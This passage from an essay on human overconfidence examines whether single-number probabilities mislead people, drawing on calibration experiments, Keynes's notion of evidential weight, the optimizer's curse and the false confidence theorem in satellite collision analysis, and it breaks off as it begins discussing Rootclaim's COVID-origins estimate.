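Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, consider Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both natural guesses about where he will go, although "Yale" is probably false. "Not Yale" is a very odd guess, even though it has a 62% chance of being true. Dorst and Mandelkern conclude that people want a guess to be informative as well as true, and that they trade one against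 the other.

In their model, a false guess is worth nothing. A true guess is worth $J^s$, where $s$ is the share of the possible answers that the guess rules out, and $J$ is a number, at least 1, for how much the guesser cares about being informative. The expected value of a guess $g$ is

$$E(g) = P(g)\,J^{s}.$$

"Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its expected value is $0.38 \times J^{3/4}$. If $J$ is 5, this comes to 1.27. The expected value is 1.52 for "Yale or Harvard", 1.32 for naming the three likeliest schools, and 1 for naming all four, so the best guess is "Yale or Harvard". If $J$ is above about 10, the best guess is "Yale". If $J$ is 1, only truth counts, so the best guess is to name all four schools, even though that is uninformative.

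The same calculation works for ranges. Suppose someone divides the possible populations of a country into ten equal bands and gives them, in order, credences of 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 20%, 12%, 8%, 5% and 2%. A range with at least a 90% chance of containing the truth has to cover seven bands. If $J$ is again 5, the best guess covers only four bands and has a 71% chance of being right. An experimenter who asked for a 90% range and got this guess would call the person overprecise, but the person's credences could be perfectly calibrated.

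If people are guessing in this way, they should give similar ranges whatever percentage the experimenter asks for, and experimenters have found 75% and 99% ranges of about the same width. People should also be less than 90% sure of their own 90% ranges. When researchers asked people for ten such ranges and then asked how many were right, the average answer was six. Finally, people should do better when they have no reason to give a narrow range. For example, when an experimenter asks separately for a number that is probably too low and one that is probably too high, neither answer is more informative for being closer to the middle. In one comparison, 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave the whole range at once and 57% of the time when they gave the two limits separately.

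This explains a good deal, and the habit is a good one in ordinary conversation. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* that very wide ranges, such as a travel time of between three hours and five days, don't help a listener. But someone who asks for a 90% range has specified how wide it should be, so a person who understands the request and gives a 71% range has made a mistake, though an understandable one. Asking for the limits separately also closed less than half of the gap, since 57% is still far below 80%.

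Paying people for good ranges would show whether they could do better, but the obvious ways of paying don't work. If each range that contains the truth earns a dollar, people do best by giving enormous ranges. If they are paid only when exactly nine of their ten ranges contain the truth, they can give nine enormous ranges and one that is sure to miss.

### Asking for the whole distribution

Soll and colleagues avoided most of these problems. They randomly chose cities from a list of 40 large American cities and asked about commuting times, incomes, home prices, education and temperatures. Participants used sliders to show how likely each band of values was for a randomly chosen case, such as one worker's commute, so they never had to decide how narrow a range to give. Their bonus was based on a version of the Brier score, so they could expect to earn the most by reporting what they believed.

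The 594 people in the first experiment were still overconfident. The researchers added up the probabilities that each person gave to the most likely band, the two most likely bands and so on, and compared these totals with the true shares. The totals were about 10 points too high on average. Participants who were told the true median for each city were overconfident by about 8 points, against 11 for the others. The median helped them put their distributions in the right place, but their distributions were no narrower than those of the people who knew less. In another experiment, the researchers gave people a useful fact for three questions and withheld it for the next three, but people did not widen their distributions when they no longer had it.

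A third experiment came closer to identifying the mistake. One group chose the band they thought was the most common of five and estimated the chance that a random case would fall in it. Their estimates averaged 41%, but the true figure for the bands they chose was 28%. Another group estimated the share of cases in the most common band, whichever band that was. Their estimates averaged 42%, and the true figure was 41%.

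The two groups should not have given the same answer. Suppose someone thinks that 40% of commuters are in the most common band, but is only 70% sure which band it is. If she has picked the wrong one, it might hold 20% of commuters. The chance that a random commuter is in her band is then 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%. Uncertainty about the band can only lower the probability. Participants who felt unsure did lower theirs, but participants who felt very sure gave probabilities higher than the other group's estimates of the share, when even someone certain of the band should go no higher than the share. Soll and colleagues think people average their epistemic and aleatory uncertainty when they should add them.

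The match between 42% and 41% is partly luck. Across six topics, the average estimates ranged only from 38% to 45%, while the true shares ranged from 30% to 51%, so people did not know the shares as well as the match suggests. The bonuses also averaged less than a dollar, and Soll and colleagues say that larger ones might have made people try harder. Even so, the result is better evidence of faulty reasoning than any quiz score, because people could find and correct the mistake without learning anything new about commuters.

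### Seeing a question as knowledge or as chance

The wording of a question can make people more or less sure without changing what they know. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 75 basketball fans for the probability that the Chicago Bulls would beat the Detroit Pistons on 21 March. The average answer was 72% among fans who read only about that game and 63% among those who read that the teams would also meet on two other dates. Seeing the extra dates presumably reminded fans that the better team doesn't always win.

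In another experiment, 100 students predicted a long series of Xs and Os. The researchers told some of them to look for a pattern, and told the others that a computer was choosing the letters at random. All the students then answered the same questions about the weather in different cities, and those who had looked for a pattern gave answers about 3 points farther from 50%.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people who saw questions as matters of knowledge gave more extreme answers but were not right more often. Their calibration was worse, but their answers better separated likely events from unlikely ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in their Brier scores. The extreme answers helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones.

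*Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an earlier draft of the same work, reports that the average answer about the sizes of oceans was 36 points from 50%, compared with 10 points for coming football games. People were completely certain in 41% of their answers about oceans and in almost none about football. Some of this difference comes from knowledge, since a person can know which ocean is bigger. But psychologists have mostly tested calibration with quiz facts, which people see as knowable, so the tests may overstate how overconfident people are about events they see as partly random. Friedman's officials, however, were more overconfident about forecasts than about facts.

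### What is left of the gap

The table compares the average gap for several kinds of question. For ranges, the gap is the difference between the stated 90% confidence and the percentage of ranges that contained the true answer.

| Form of the answer | Choice of questions | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two-choice | mostly picked by researchers | 9 points |
| Two-choice | drawn at random | 1 point |
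| Two-choice, 65% right | drawn at random | 5 points |
| Full distribution, paid | drawn at random | 10 points |
| Probability of one band out of five, paid | drawn at random | 13 points |
| 90% range | varies | more than 40 points |

On two-choice questions, little of the measured gap is left for faulty reasoning to explain. Random error could easily account for most of the 5-point gap on hard questions, and people seem to know fairly well how often their answers to ordinary questions are right.

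The gap for full distributions is harder to explain without faulty reasoning. Trick questions cannot be the cause, and neither can a wish to be informative, at least in the form Dorst and Mandelkern describe. Random error may explain part of the 10 points, because the band that someone rates highest is more likely than the others to have been rated too high by mistake, like the careless woman's 90% answers. Random error is less likely to explain the 13 points, since those participants chose a band before they gave it a probability.

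For ranges, a large part of the gap comes from how the experimenter asks. The shortfall for 80% ranges was 41 points when people named the whole range at once and 23 points when they gave each limit separately. Nobody has shown that the remaining 23 points would persist with random questions and well-designed payments, but they are unlikely to disappear, because people who gave full distributions under those conditions were still overconfident.

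## Whether a single number makes people overconfident

People are overconfident even when they fill in a whole distribution, so single numbers cannot be the only cause. Critics of point probabilities make a more limited complaint. They think that putting one exact figure on a poorly understood question makes people surer of the answer than they would otherwise have been. The critics rarely spell the argument out, but it seems to have four steps:

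1. Thin evidence is compatible with many different probabilities.
2. A single number records which way the evidence points, but not how much evidence there is.
3. People who use the number treat it as better supported than it is.
4. Their confidence therefore outruns their knowledge.

The argument depends almost entirely on whether people treat the number as better supported than it is. The points about evidence make this plausible but can't establish it, because it is a claim about how people behave. A cheap thermometer also gives a reading with no sign of its accuracy, but its owner may know not to trust the last digit.

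### What thin evidence allows

Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first holds fifty black marbles and fifty white ones. The second holds only black and white marbles, in unknown proportions. The colours in the third are unknown. For the first urn, the chance of drawing a black marble is 50%. For the second, one can also argue for 50%, because nothing favours either colour. For the third, the same argument gives different answers depending on how one lists the possibilities. The answer is 50% if they are "black" and "not black", but 1 in 11 if they are the eleven basic colour words of English.

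Vallinder is discussing the philosopher James Joyce, who thinks that anyone with an exact credence about the second or third urn is acting on evidence they don't have and should hold a set of probabilities instead.

Evidence can leave every chance open, though, and still support one credence. Joyce himself gives a case in which an urn holds biased coins, and for every coin that favours heads there is another that favours tails by the same amount. Someone picks a coin at random. Its chance of landing heads could be anything, but 50% is exactly the right credence for the first toss.

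Ordinary questions lack this symmetry. Vallinder wonders whether his friend Jakob will have a phaal, an extremely hot curry, for dinner tonight. Jakob loves spicy food, and they have eaten phaal together a few times in the past year. A probability of 0.1% seems too low and 90% far too high, but nothing Vallinder knows settles whether to say 3% or 6%. For questions like this, thin evidence does seem to allow many probabilities.

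But an arbitrary choice need not be overconfident, and picking a number arbitrarily from a small range does very little harm by itself. If 6% is the best credence and Vallinder says 3%, his expected Brier score is worse by 0.03², or 0.0009. The score of the person whose 90% claims came true 60% of the time was worse by 0.09, a hundred times as much.

### Weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the missing quantity "weight." In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) says that the probability of a claim depends on the balance of evidence for and against it, whereas its weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes compares an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with one whose proportions are unknown. The chance of drawing white is 50% for both, but the 50% for the first urn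 has more weight.

Another economist, Knight (1921), used a similar case in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. One man knows only that an urn contains red and black balls, and another knows that there are three red balls for every black one. Knight admitted that if the first man had to bet, he would have to act as if the chances were equal. But he thought that business mostly involves ignorance that nobody can reduce to known proportions. He called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. A champagne maker who knows what share of his bottles will burst faces a risk, and can treat the loss as a fixed cost.

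With coins, the difference is easy to calculate. Suppose that one coin is certainly fair and that another has an unknown bias. Call the second coin's chance of heads θ, and suppose that someone thinks every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a *uniform prior*. She says 50% for the next toss of either coin. Then each coin lands heads three times in a row. For the fair coin, she should still say 50%. For the other, three heads are much likelier if θ is high, and her probability for a fourth is

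$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^4\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^3\,d\theta} = \frac{1/5}{1/4} = 80\%.$$

In general, after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses she should put the chance of heads on the next toss at $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This rule comes from Laplace, and Keynes was scathing about how people had used it: "No other formula in the alchemy of logic has exerted more astonishing powers." The uniform prior is only her assumption about the coin. If she thought that mints rarely make badly biased coins, three heads should change her estimate much less.

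So a bare 50% doesn't tell a listener which coin the speaker has in mind, but the speaker may still know the difference. If the listener asks her for the chance of two heads in a row, she will say 25% for the fair coin and 33% for the other. She can recover the weight from her credences about several questions, though not from the 50% alone.

Keynes ended his chapter unsure whether weight had much practical importance. He returned to it in his *General Theory*, where he advised against relying heavily on very uncertain matters when forming expectations. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) notes that he added a footnote explaining that "very uncertain" did not mean "very improbable". Whether weight matters in practice depends on who is using the number and for what.

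### People who hear the number

Someone who hears a number from an adviser has to guess how well founded it is, and its exactness is one of the few clues available. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) showed people exact and round answers that others had supposedly given to geography questions, such as 2,611 and 2,600 miles (InvestmentNews, *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*). People thought that those who gave exact answers were more confident. In a second experiment, 163 people played a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*, guessing prices with the help of suggestions from an audience. Some suggestions were round, such as $60, and others exact, such as $63. The players then chose whose advice they wanted in later rounds, and they clearly preferred the exact advisers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt.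 Trust me*.

They may have been right to. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, had 40 people read forty facts and then recall the numbers in twenty of them. All the true numbers had four digits and none ended in zero, but about half of the answers did, mostly because people rounded when they were unsure. People's more exact answers tended to be more accurate, although the link was weak, with an average correlation of 0.22. Exactness is therefore a real clue, but it stops working for people who are always exact. Seven participants never rounded, and their answers were off by 23.3% on average, compared with 12.6% for everyone else. They seem to have made up the final digits when they couldn't remember them. (Seven people is very few, but a spreadsheet has the same fault, since it prints decimals whatever someone has typed into it.)

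Researchers, like other listeners, can take a number more exactly than the speaker meant it. Someone who says a quantity is between 100 and 500 may mean the ends only roughly, but a psychologist scoring the range treats them as exact. Welsh and colleagues found that allowing for rounding changed how well calibrated people looked on a test of overconfidence by 9%.

These experiments were about distances, prices and other quantities, not probabilities. A person who says 2,611 miles has probably looked it up, but nobody can look up the chance of a war in the same way. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* warns that a guess of 12% for a famine declaration would sound accurate to the nearest percentage point. That concern is reasonable, but these experiments don't show that listeners make this mistake.

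Most experiments that did use probabilities tested something else. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme numbers. Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one, according to Wake Forest University, where Stone worked. That preference gives advisers a reason to exaggerate, but both advisers gave single numbers, so the experiment can't show that single numbers cause overconfidence.

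The preference also has limits. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) describe eyewitness testimony experiments in which mistakes badly damaged the credibility of confident witnesses but hurt hesitant ones much less. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who score well on a test of careful thinking often take high confidence as a sign of incompetence.

The most direct test of a single number against a number with a range comes from Gaertig and Simmons (2023), who studied whether a range makes people more willing to take advice. In one experiment, people predicted the total points in American football games and then saw a statistical model's prediction. Some read only that its best prediction was 45 points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Everyone then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's, and earned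 more money if the one they submitted was close.

People who saw only the 45 chose the model slightly less often, although they should have chosen it more often if a bare number seems more authoritative. Across 12 studies with 17,615 participants, advice that came with a range was more likely to be followed in 11, but the difference was only about 3 percentage points and was not always statistically significant. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes similar results for weather and climate forecasts, where people trusted single figures less than ranges.

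This is good evidence that listeners aren't generally overimpressed by single numbers. But people can follow a forecast without being sure of it, and someone who chose the model's 45 might still have thought it could easily be off by 20. Ranges can mislead listeners too. The effect in Gaertig and Simmons's studies did not depend on how good the advice was, so a range could also make bad advice a little more persuasive. Teigen reports that people often think every value in a range is equally likely. They also tend to count a forecast as right if the outcome falls exactly on the edge of the range, whatever confidence the forecaster stated.

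### People who calculate with the number

Suppose that someone hears "50%" for the coin of unknown bias and wants to know how many heads to expect in 100 tosses. If she treats 50% as the coin's known chance, she will be 96% sure of getting between 40 and 60 heads. If she remembers that she knows nothing about the bias and uses the uniform prior, the probability of exactly $k$ heads is

$$\binom{100}{k}\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{100-k}\,d\theta = \frac{1}{101}$$

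for every $k$ from 0 to 100. All 101 totals are equally likely, and 21 of them lie between 40 and 60, so the chance is 21/101, or about 21%. To be 96% sure, she would need a range from 2 heads to 98.

She was right to say 50% for each toss, but she wrongly treated the tosses as unrelated, because an early run of heads makes later heads more likely. Election forecasters face the same problem when a polling error in one state tends to appear in others.

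The table shows how the answers change as someone gains evidence. In every row but the last, the person starts from the uniform prior and half of the tosses so far have landed heads. In the last row, they know that the coin is fair.

| Evidence about the coin | Next toss is heads | Next toss is heads, after three more heads | 40 to 60 heads in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 80% | 21% |
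| 18 tosses | 50% | 57% | 61% |
| 98 tosses | 50% | 51% | 86% |
| known to be fair | 50% | 50% | 96% |

The probability for the next toss is the same in every row, but the other two columns change gradually. This makes it hard to accept a sharp line between Knight's risk and uncertainty. MichaelA (2020) makes the same point in *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities*, a review on a forum whose members often use such probabilities to compare charities. He prefers to say that some probabilities are more trustworthy than others.

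The weight of someone's evidence isn't quite the same as how spread out their beliefs are, though the two go together for coins. In one of Keynes's examples, a quantity could be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, and new evidence shows that it must be 5, 8 or 9. This adds to the evidence but leaves the probabilities more spread out.

Treating a poorly supported estimate as a known chance can be expensive. Suppose a champagne maker knows that 10% of his bottles burst. Out of 1,000, he will almost always lose between 80 and 120, so he can safely set aside enough money to cover 120. A newcomer thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, so he also gives any one bottle a 10% chance of bursting. But he will lose either about 50 bottles or about 150, so if he too sets aside enough for 120, he has about an even chance of running out.

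The weight of evidence matters even for a single bet if you can learn more first. Suppose someone offers you an even one-dollar bet on the next toss and lets you choose heads or tails. Watching a practice toss wouldn't help with a fair coin. With the coin of unknown bias, you could bet on whichever side came up in the practice toss and win two times out of three, for an average gain of 33 cents. Watching three practice tosses would raise your average gain to 40 cents, and knowing the exact bias would raise it to 50 cents. If each practice toss costs 10 cents, the best choice is to pay for one and then bet. Keynes found it very confusing how much evidence people should gather before acting, and saw no clear principle for deciding. A calculation like this one answers the question, at least in simple cases. But someone who treated the second coin's 50% as a known chance would see no reason to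 pay for any tosses.

These calculations show how large the errors are when someone makes the mistake, but not how often people make it. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* measured how far people shifted their best guess when one direction of error was worse than the other. For example, someone who expects a 40-minute drive to the airport should allow much more time than that, because missing a flight is worse than a long wait, and the less sure she is, the more time she should allow. People shifted their guesses less than they should have, given what they actually knew.

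That result shows people putting too much faith in their best guess. It doesn't show that having to name a guess caused this, because they might have been too sure already. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) argue in *Known Unknowns* that overconfidence often comes from neglecting missing evidence. If so, people may be overconfident before anyone asks them for a number.

### People who pick the highest number

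People sometimes compare many options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose a donor is looking at ten charities that do the same amount of good per dollar. She estimates how much good each one does, and her estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, too high as often as too low. She gives her money to the charity with the highest estimate. Because the charities are equally good, that estimate is the one with the highest error, so it will be about 1.54 too high on average. With two charities it would be about 0.56 too high, and with a hundred about 2.5.

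This is the *optimizer's curse*. None of the donor's estimates was biased, but she chose the highest, which is probably too high, so on average she will be disappointed. The same applies if the estimates are probabilities, such as the chances that each of ten campaigns will change a law.

MichaelA points out that the curse often makes no difference to which option is best. It only makes the best option look better than it is. If the donor knows less about some charities than others, though, it can change the choice. Suppose that the true values of charities vary around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The donor can correct each estimate by multiplying it by

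$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. If a well-studied charity has an estimate of 1.5 and an error of 1, the corrected estimate is 0.75. If a little-known charity has an estimate of 4 and an error of 3, the corrected estimate is only 0.4. A donor who saw only 1.5 and 4 would choose the wrong charity by a large margin.

I think this is the strongest case against bare numbers, because it shows that dropping the weight can reverse a decision.

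But the charge holds only if the alternative is better, and people who use no numbers have the same problem. Chris Smith, whose account of the curse MichaelA quotes, admits that a donor who just has a good feeling about one charity is also likely to have picked one she overrates. She can't apply the correction either, because it requires a figure for the size of her errors. Smith adds that looking at an option from several angles may reduce the problem, and MichaelA replies that people can do the same with several numerical models.

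### Numbers compared with the alternatives

Friedman's officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, and phrases that mean about the same probability can lead people to different decisions. Teigen describes an experiment in which people read about Marianne, a migraine patient considering a new and controversial treatment. Some read that there was "some possibility" that it would help, and others that this was "quite uncertain". People take both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%, but nearly everyone in the first group said that she should try the treatment, compared with only a third of the second. Among those who read a numerical probability instead, 58% recommended it.

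Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 258 people to imagine a financial adviser who said a stock was either "unlikely" to rise substantially or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. People thought better of the adviser who had given the number if the stock then rose, and of the one who had said "unlikely" if it fell. For "likely" and 70%, the format made no difference. In a second experiment, the word gave people a clearer idea of what the adviser recommended, and the number a clearer idea of the probability. So an adviser who uses words to avoid sounding too sure may give a stronger recommendation than she intended.

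Another reply is that a careful person keeps the whole distribution over the coin's bias, rather than one number, and works out 50%, 80% or 21% from it as needed. MichaelA recommends this, along with wide ranges and checks on how much a result changes when the inputs do. This is good advice, and it would prevent the errors with the coin, the champagne and the charities. But it is an argument for careful statistical modelling and doesn't justify the habit of saying only "20%". MichaelA also concedes that people may still focus on the best guess and trust it too much, even when they can see the whole distribution.

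One advantage of numbers over vague words is that they make overconfidence visible. Friedman's briefing could show officials how far off earlier participants had been because those participants had answered in percentages. But this helps only people who answer many questions and keep the results, and the critics mostly worry about questions that come up once.

MichaelA's review also covers a drawback of numerical models that has little to do with overconfidence. They can leave out things people know but can't put into words. A fire lieutenant once ordered his crew out of a house because he felt uneasy, moments before the living-room floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. When the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed him, the lieutenant eventually recalled that the room had been too hot and the fire too quiet. If he had calculated the risk from a list of factors, he would probably have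 left out how quiet the fire was. MichaelA concludes that intuition may beat a model where people have had long practice and quick, clear feedback. People become well calibrated under much the same conditions, which poorly understood questions rarely meet.

MichaelA thinks the argument about overconfidence could go either way, but he takes more seriously the risk that a published number will stick in other people's minds. Jason Schukraft, who studied whether invertebrates have feelings, declined to publish probabilities partly because he expected readers to repeat the figures and ignore everything around them. MichaelA's review cites no experiment on whether people who use numbers become more confident than people who rely on their feelings, so his uncertainty on that point seems right.

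### Which parts of the charge hold up

The claim that people treat a number as better supported than it is combines several claims, and the evidence for them varies widely. Experiments show that speakers seem more confident when they give exact distances and prices, and that people often prefer advisers who state extreme probabilities. But when researchers directly compared a best guess given alone with the same guess given with a range, listeners followed the guess slightly less when it was given alone.

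Arithmetic shows how large an error people make when they use a single number to calculate or choose. Someone who treats the 50% for the unknown coin as a known chance will be 96% sure of something that is 21% likely, and someone who ranks options by noisy estimates without correcting them will overrate the winner. This doesn't tell us how often people make these errors, but evidence that they rely too heavily on their best guesses suggests that the errors are common.

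It is still a conjecture that stating a number makes the speaker more confident. To test it, researchers could randomly ask some people for a point probability on a poorly understood question, others for a verbal judgement, and a third group for nothing. Everyone would then decide how much to pay for more evidence, or how much money to set aside in case they were wrong. If those who gave a number paid less for evidence and set aside less money, the critics would be right about the speaker as well. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

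## How poor data can produce near-certainty: the false confidence theorem

In the coin example, 50% was a sound credence for the next toss, and the errors came from how people used it. For satellite operators, the problem is the computed probability itself, which can come close to certainty for the claim they care about most just because their data are bad.

### Why worse tracking makes satellites look safer

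When two objects in orbit are due to pass close to each other, operators have to decide whether to move one of them. Moving a satellite interrupts its work and carries risks, such as a stuck thruster. Operators therefore compute the probability of a collision and typically move only if it is at least 1 in 10,000, according to Hejduk, Snow and Newman's *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, written for NASA's collision-avoidance programme.

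The operators start with an estimate of where one object will be relative to the other at their closest approach, with a typical error S in each direction. They treat the true position as spread around this estimate in a bell curve of width S, and calculate how much of the curve falls inside a disc of radius R, the combined size of the two objects.

As S grows, the curve spreads over a larger area while the disc stays the same size, so the share inside the disc eventually shrinks. The share is largest when the estimate is a direct hit, and even then it is only

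$$P_{\max} = 1 - e^{-R^2/2S^2}.$$

*Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that if S is ten times R, the computed probability of a collision can never exceed 0.5%. An analyst will then be at least 99.5% sure that the satellites are safe, even if they are on a collision course and the estimated miss distance is zero. The computed probability can never reach a warning threshold of 0.00044 if S is more than about 34 times R, or a threshold of 1 in 10,000 if S is more than about 71 times R.

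The table gives the computed probability of a collision for two objects with a combined size of 10 metres.

| Tracking error | Estimate is a direct hit | Estimate is a miss by 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 39% | almost 0 |
| 30 m | 5.4% | 0.02% |
| 70 m | 1.0% | 0.37% |
| 100 m | 0.50% | 0.30% |
| 340 m | 0.043% | 0.041% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% | 0.005% |

In the last column, the probability rises at first, because a larger error makes it more believable that the true miss distance is much smaller than 100 metres. It then falls, which engineers call *probability dilution*. In the bottom row, the probability is practically the same whether the estimate is a direct hit or a miss.

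Hejduk and colleagues compare this to two cars in a large car park. If you know that they are at opposite ends, you can be sure that they aren't next to each other. If you know only that both are somewhere in the car park, you can still be fairly sure, but only because few pairs of cars are next to each other. Someone who hears "99.5% safe" can't tell which of these reasons the figure is based on.

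### The theorem and its proof

Balch and colleagues proved that the satellites are one case of something general. Suppose that someone wants to know a quantity θ, such as the position of one satellite relative to another. The data Y vary randomly in a way that depends on θ. From each possible data set, a method produces a probability distribution for θ, and the density of this distribution is bounded, meaning that it has no infinitely high spike. Then for any true value of θ, and any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A of possible values such that

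$$\theta \notin A \quad\text{and}\quad P_\theta\{\Pi_Y(A) \ge 1-\alpha\} \ge p.$$

Here $\Pi_Y(A)$ is the probability that the method gives to the claim that θ is in A, and $P_\theta$ is the frequency over repeated data sets when θ is the true value. The claim is false because θ is not in A. If α is 0.01 and p is 0.99, the method gives this false claim a probability of at least 99% in at least 99% of data sets. *False confidence* is this tendency to frequently give high probability to a particular false claim.

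The proof relies on the density having a finite highest value in each data set. These values differ, but there is a number M that the density stays below in at least a share p of data sets. In those data sets, a region around the true value with a volume of at most α/M has a probability of at most M × α/M, which is α. By additivity, the claim that the true value lies outside the region gets a probability of at least 1 − α. This claim is false because the region contains the true value.

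For the satellites, the density is at most $1/(2\pi S^2)$ and the disc has an area of $\pi R^2$, so the probability of a collision is at most $R^2/2S^2$. That is 0.5% when S is ten times R. This limit holds for every data set, so here p is 1.

The theorem holds however the method arrived at its probabilities, as long as they are additive and θ varies continuously. If a question has only two possible answers, there is no small region around the true value and the proof fails. So the theorem doesn't directly cover a forecast such as a 70% chance of war.

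### Is it only a trick?

The proof uses a region drawn around the right answer, which seems like cheating. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* compares this to drawing a circle around a bullet hole. If the circle is small enough, you would have been nearly certain before the shot that the bullet would land outside it, and that isn't a flaw in probability.

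This is a fair description of the proof, and Martin, who helped prove the theorem, concedes much of it. In *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024), he writes that the existence of such claims is in a sense "obvious", and that this is partly why statisticians have not taken the theorem very seriously. He replies that people act on some of the affected claims. In the satellite example, the disc's size comes from the satellites, not from anyone looking at the answer, and operators want to know whether the true position is outside the disc even before they have any data.

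Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, give another example in which the affected range is wide. Two quantities are 0.1 and 0.01, so their ratio is 10. Someone who doesn't know these values takes 100 noisy measurements of each and uses a standard method to compute a probability distribution for the ratio. In more than 80% of simulated data sets, the distribution gave at least 95% probability to the false claim that the ratio was not between 6 and 14. The averages had errors of about 0.1, ten times the smaller quantity, so the data contained almost no information about the ratio and did not justify that confidence.

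Martin's 2024 paper partly explains which claims are affected. They include claims that the truth lies outside a convex region, such as a disc. Suppose the true position is exactly on the edge of the disc, and consider the straight line that touches the disc there. The claim that the position is beyond the line is unaffected, because over repeated data sets its probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is above 95% only 5% of the time. But "outside the disc" covers everything beyond the line and also the part of the near side that is not in the disc, so it always gets a higher probability. In Martin's example, this false claim never gets less than 60%.

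Claims with a straight boundary, such as "this quantity is below 5", are mostly safe. Martin suspects that claims about distances, ratios, products and other non-linear combinations all have at least a mild form of the problem, but he hasn't proved it. In an earlier paper, *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2019), he argues that the real danger is not knowing which claims are affected. People like a full probability distribution because they can use it to answer any question, but it doesn't show which answers to distrust.

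### Collisions really are rare

Another objection is that 99.5% may be right. Space is vast and satellites are small, so two objects we know very little about will almost certainly miss each other. Similarly, if one lottery ticket in 1,000 wins and every ticket holder is 99.9% sure of losing, the ticket holders as a group are perfectly calibrated, even though each winner was 99.9% sure of something false.

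The same can happen with the satellites. Suppose that over many encounters the true positions are spread evenly over a disc with a radius of 1 kilometre. With a combined size of 10 metres, one encounter in 10,000 ends in a collision. If the tracking error is 100 metres, about 3 in 1,000 of the encounters with an estimated miss of 100 metres will be collisions, as in the table. Yet before every collision, the analyst was at least 99.5% sure of safety. The analyst is well calibrated when we group encounters by the analyst's stated probability, but falsely confident when we group them by whether they ended in a collision. Calibration studies and studies of opinion revision disagreed for a similar reason.

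Whether the 99.5% is a mistake depends on the *prior*, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data. The standard calculation uses a flat prior, which treats every relative position as equally likely. Martin separates people who believe their prior from those who choose a flat one because they know nothing. He agrees that false confidence is no concern if the prior comes from real frequencies. For example, if such a prior gives collisions a chance of 1 in 10,000, the data will raise that to more than 1 in 100 at most 1% of the time, which is as it should be if collisions are that rare. But if the chance is that low only because a flat prior spreads probability thinly over a huge area, the same arithmetic keeps it low for no good reason.

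Nobody seems to know how well the flat prior matches real encounters. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, tried to estimate a better one from the Hubble Space Telescope's records for 2021 to 2024, but the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their own work. They also compared the total collision risk from the usual calculation with the risk from a model of the debris in orbit. The two agreed for one satellite, but for another the usual calculation gave a much higher risk. If probability dilution made the usual calculation badly understate the overall risk, one would expect its total to be lower than the model's. This is only weak evidence against such an understatement, because the debris model could be wrong too.

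A low threshold also protects operators much better than the 99.5% suggests. If two satellites are heading for a direct hit, the chance that the computed probability will reach a threshold T is

$$1 - 2T\,\frac{S^2}{R^2},$$

or zero if this is negative. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and an error ten times the combined size, the operators will get an alarm 98% of the time. They are at least 99.5% sure of safety, but a 0.5% chance of a collision is fifty times what they need to act. With an error fifty times the combined size, they will get an alarm only half the time.

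Morris and colleagues averaged this chance over the real encounters of three satellites and found 71% for Terra, 70% for NOAA 20 and only 39% for the Fermi space telescope. These figures exclude collisions with debris too small to track. Operators using their usual method would estimate that Terra avoids 91% of its collision risk, rather than 71%. Dilution therefore matters in practice, even if collisions are as rare as the objectors say.

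### A guessed 10% in the dispute over COVID's origins

The LessWrong post applies the idea to Rootclaim, an organisation that publishes probabilities for disputed questions. Rootclaim argued that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. According to the post, its strongest piece of evidence was a clean insertion of 12 letters in the virus's genetic code, which it considered 20 times more likely if the virus came from a lab. Rootclaim put the chance of such an insertion at 10% if researchers had modified the virus. It said it chose this figure because it could not be sure what the researchers would have considered.

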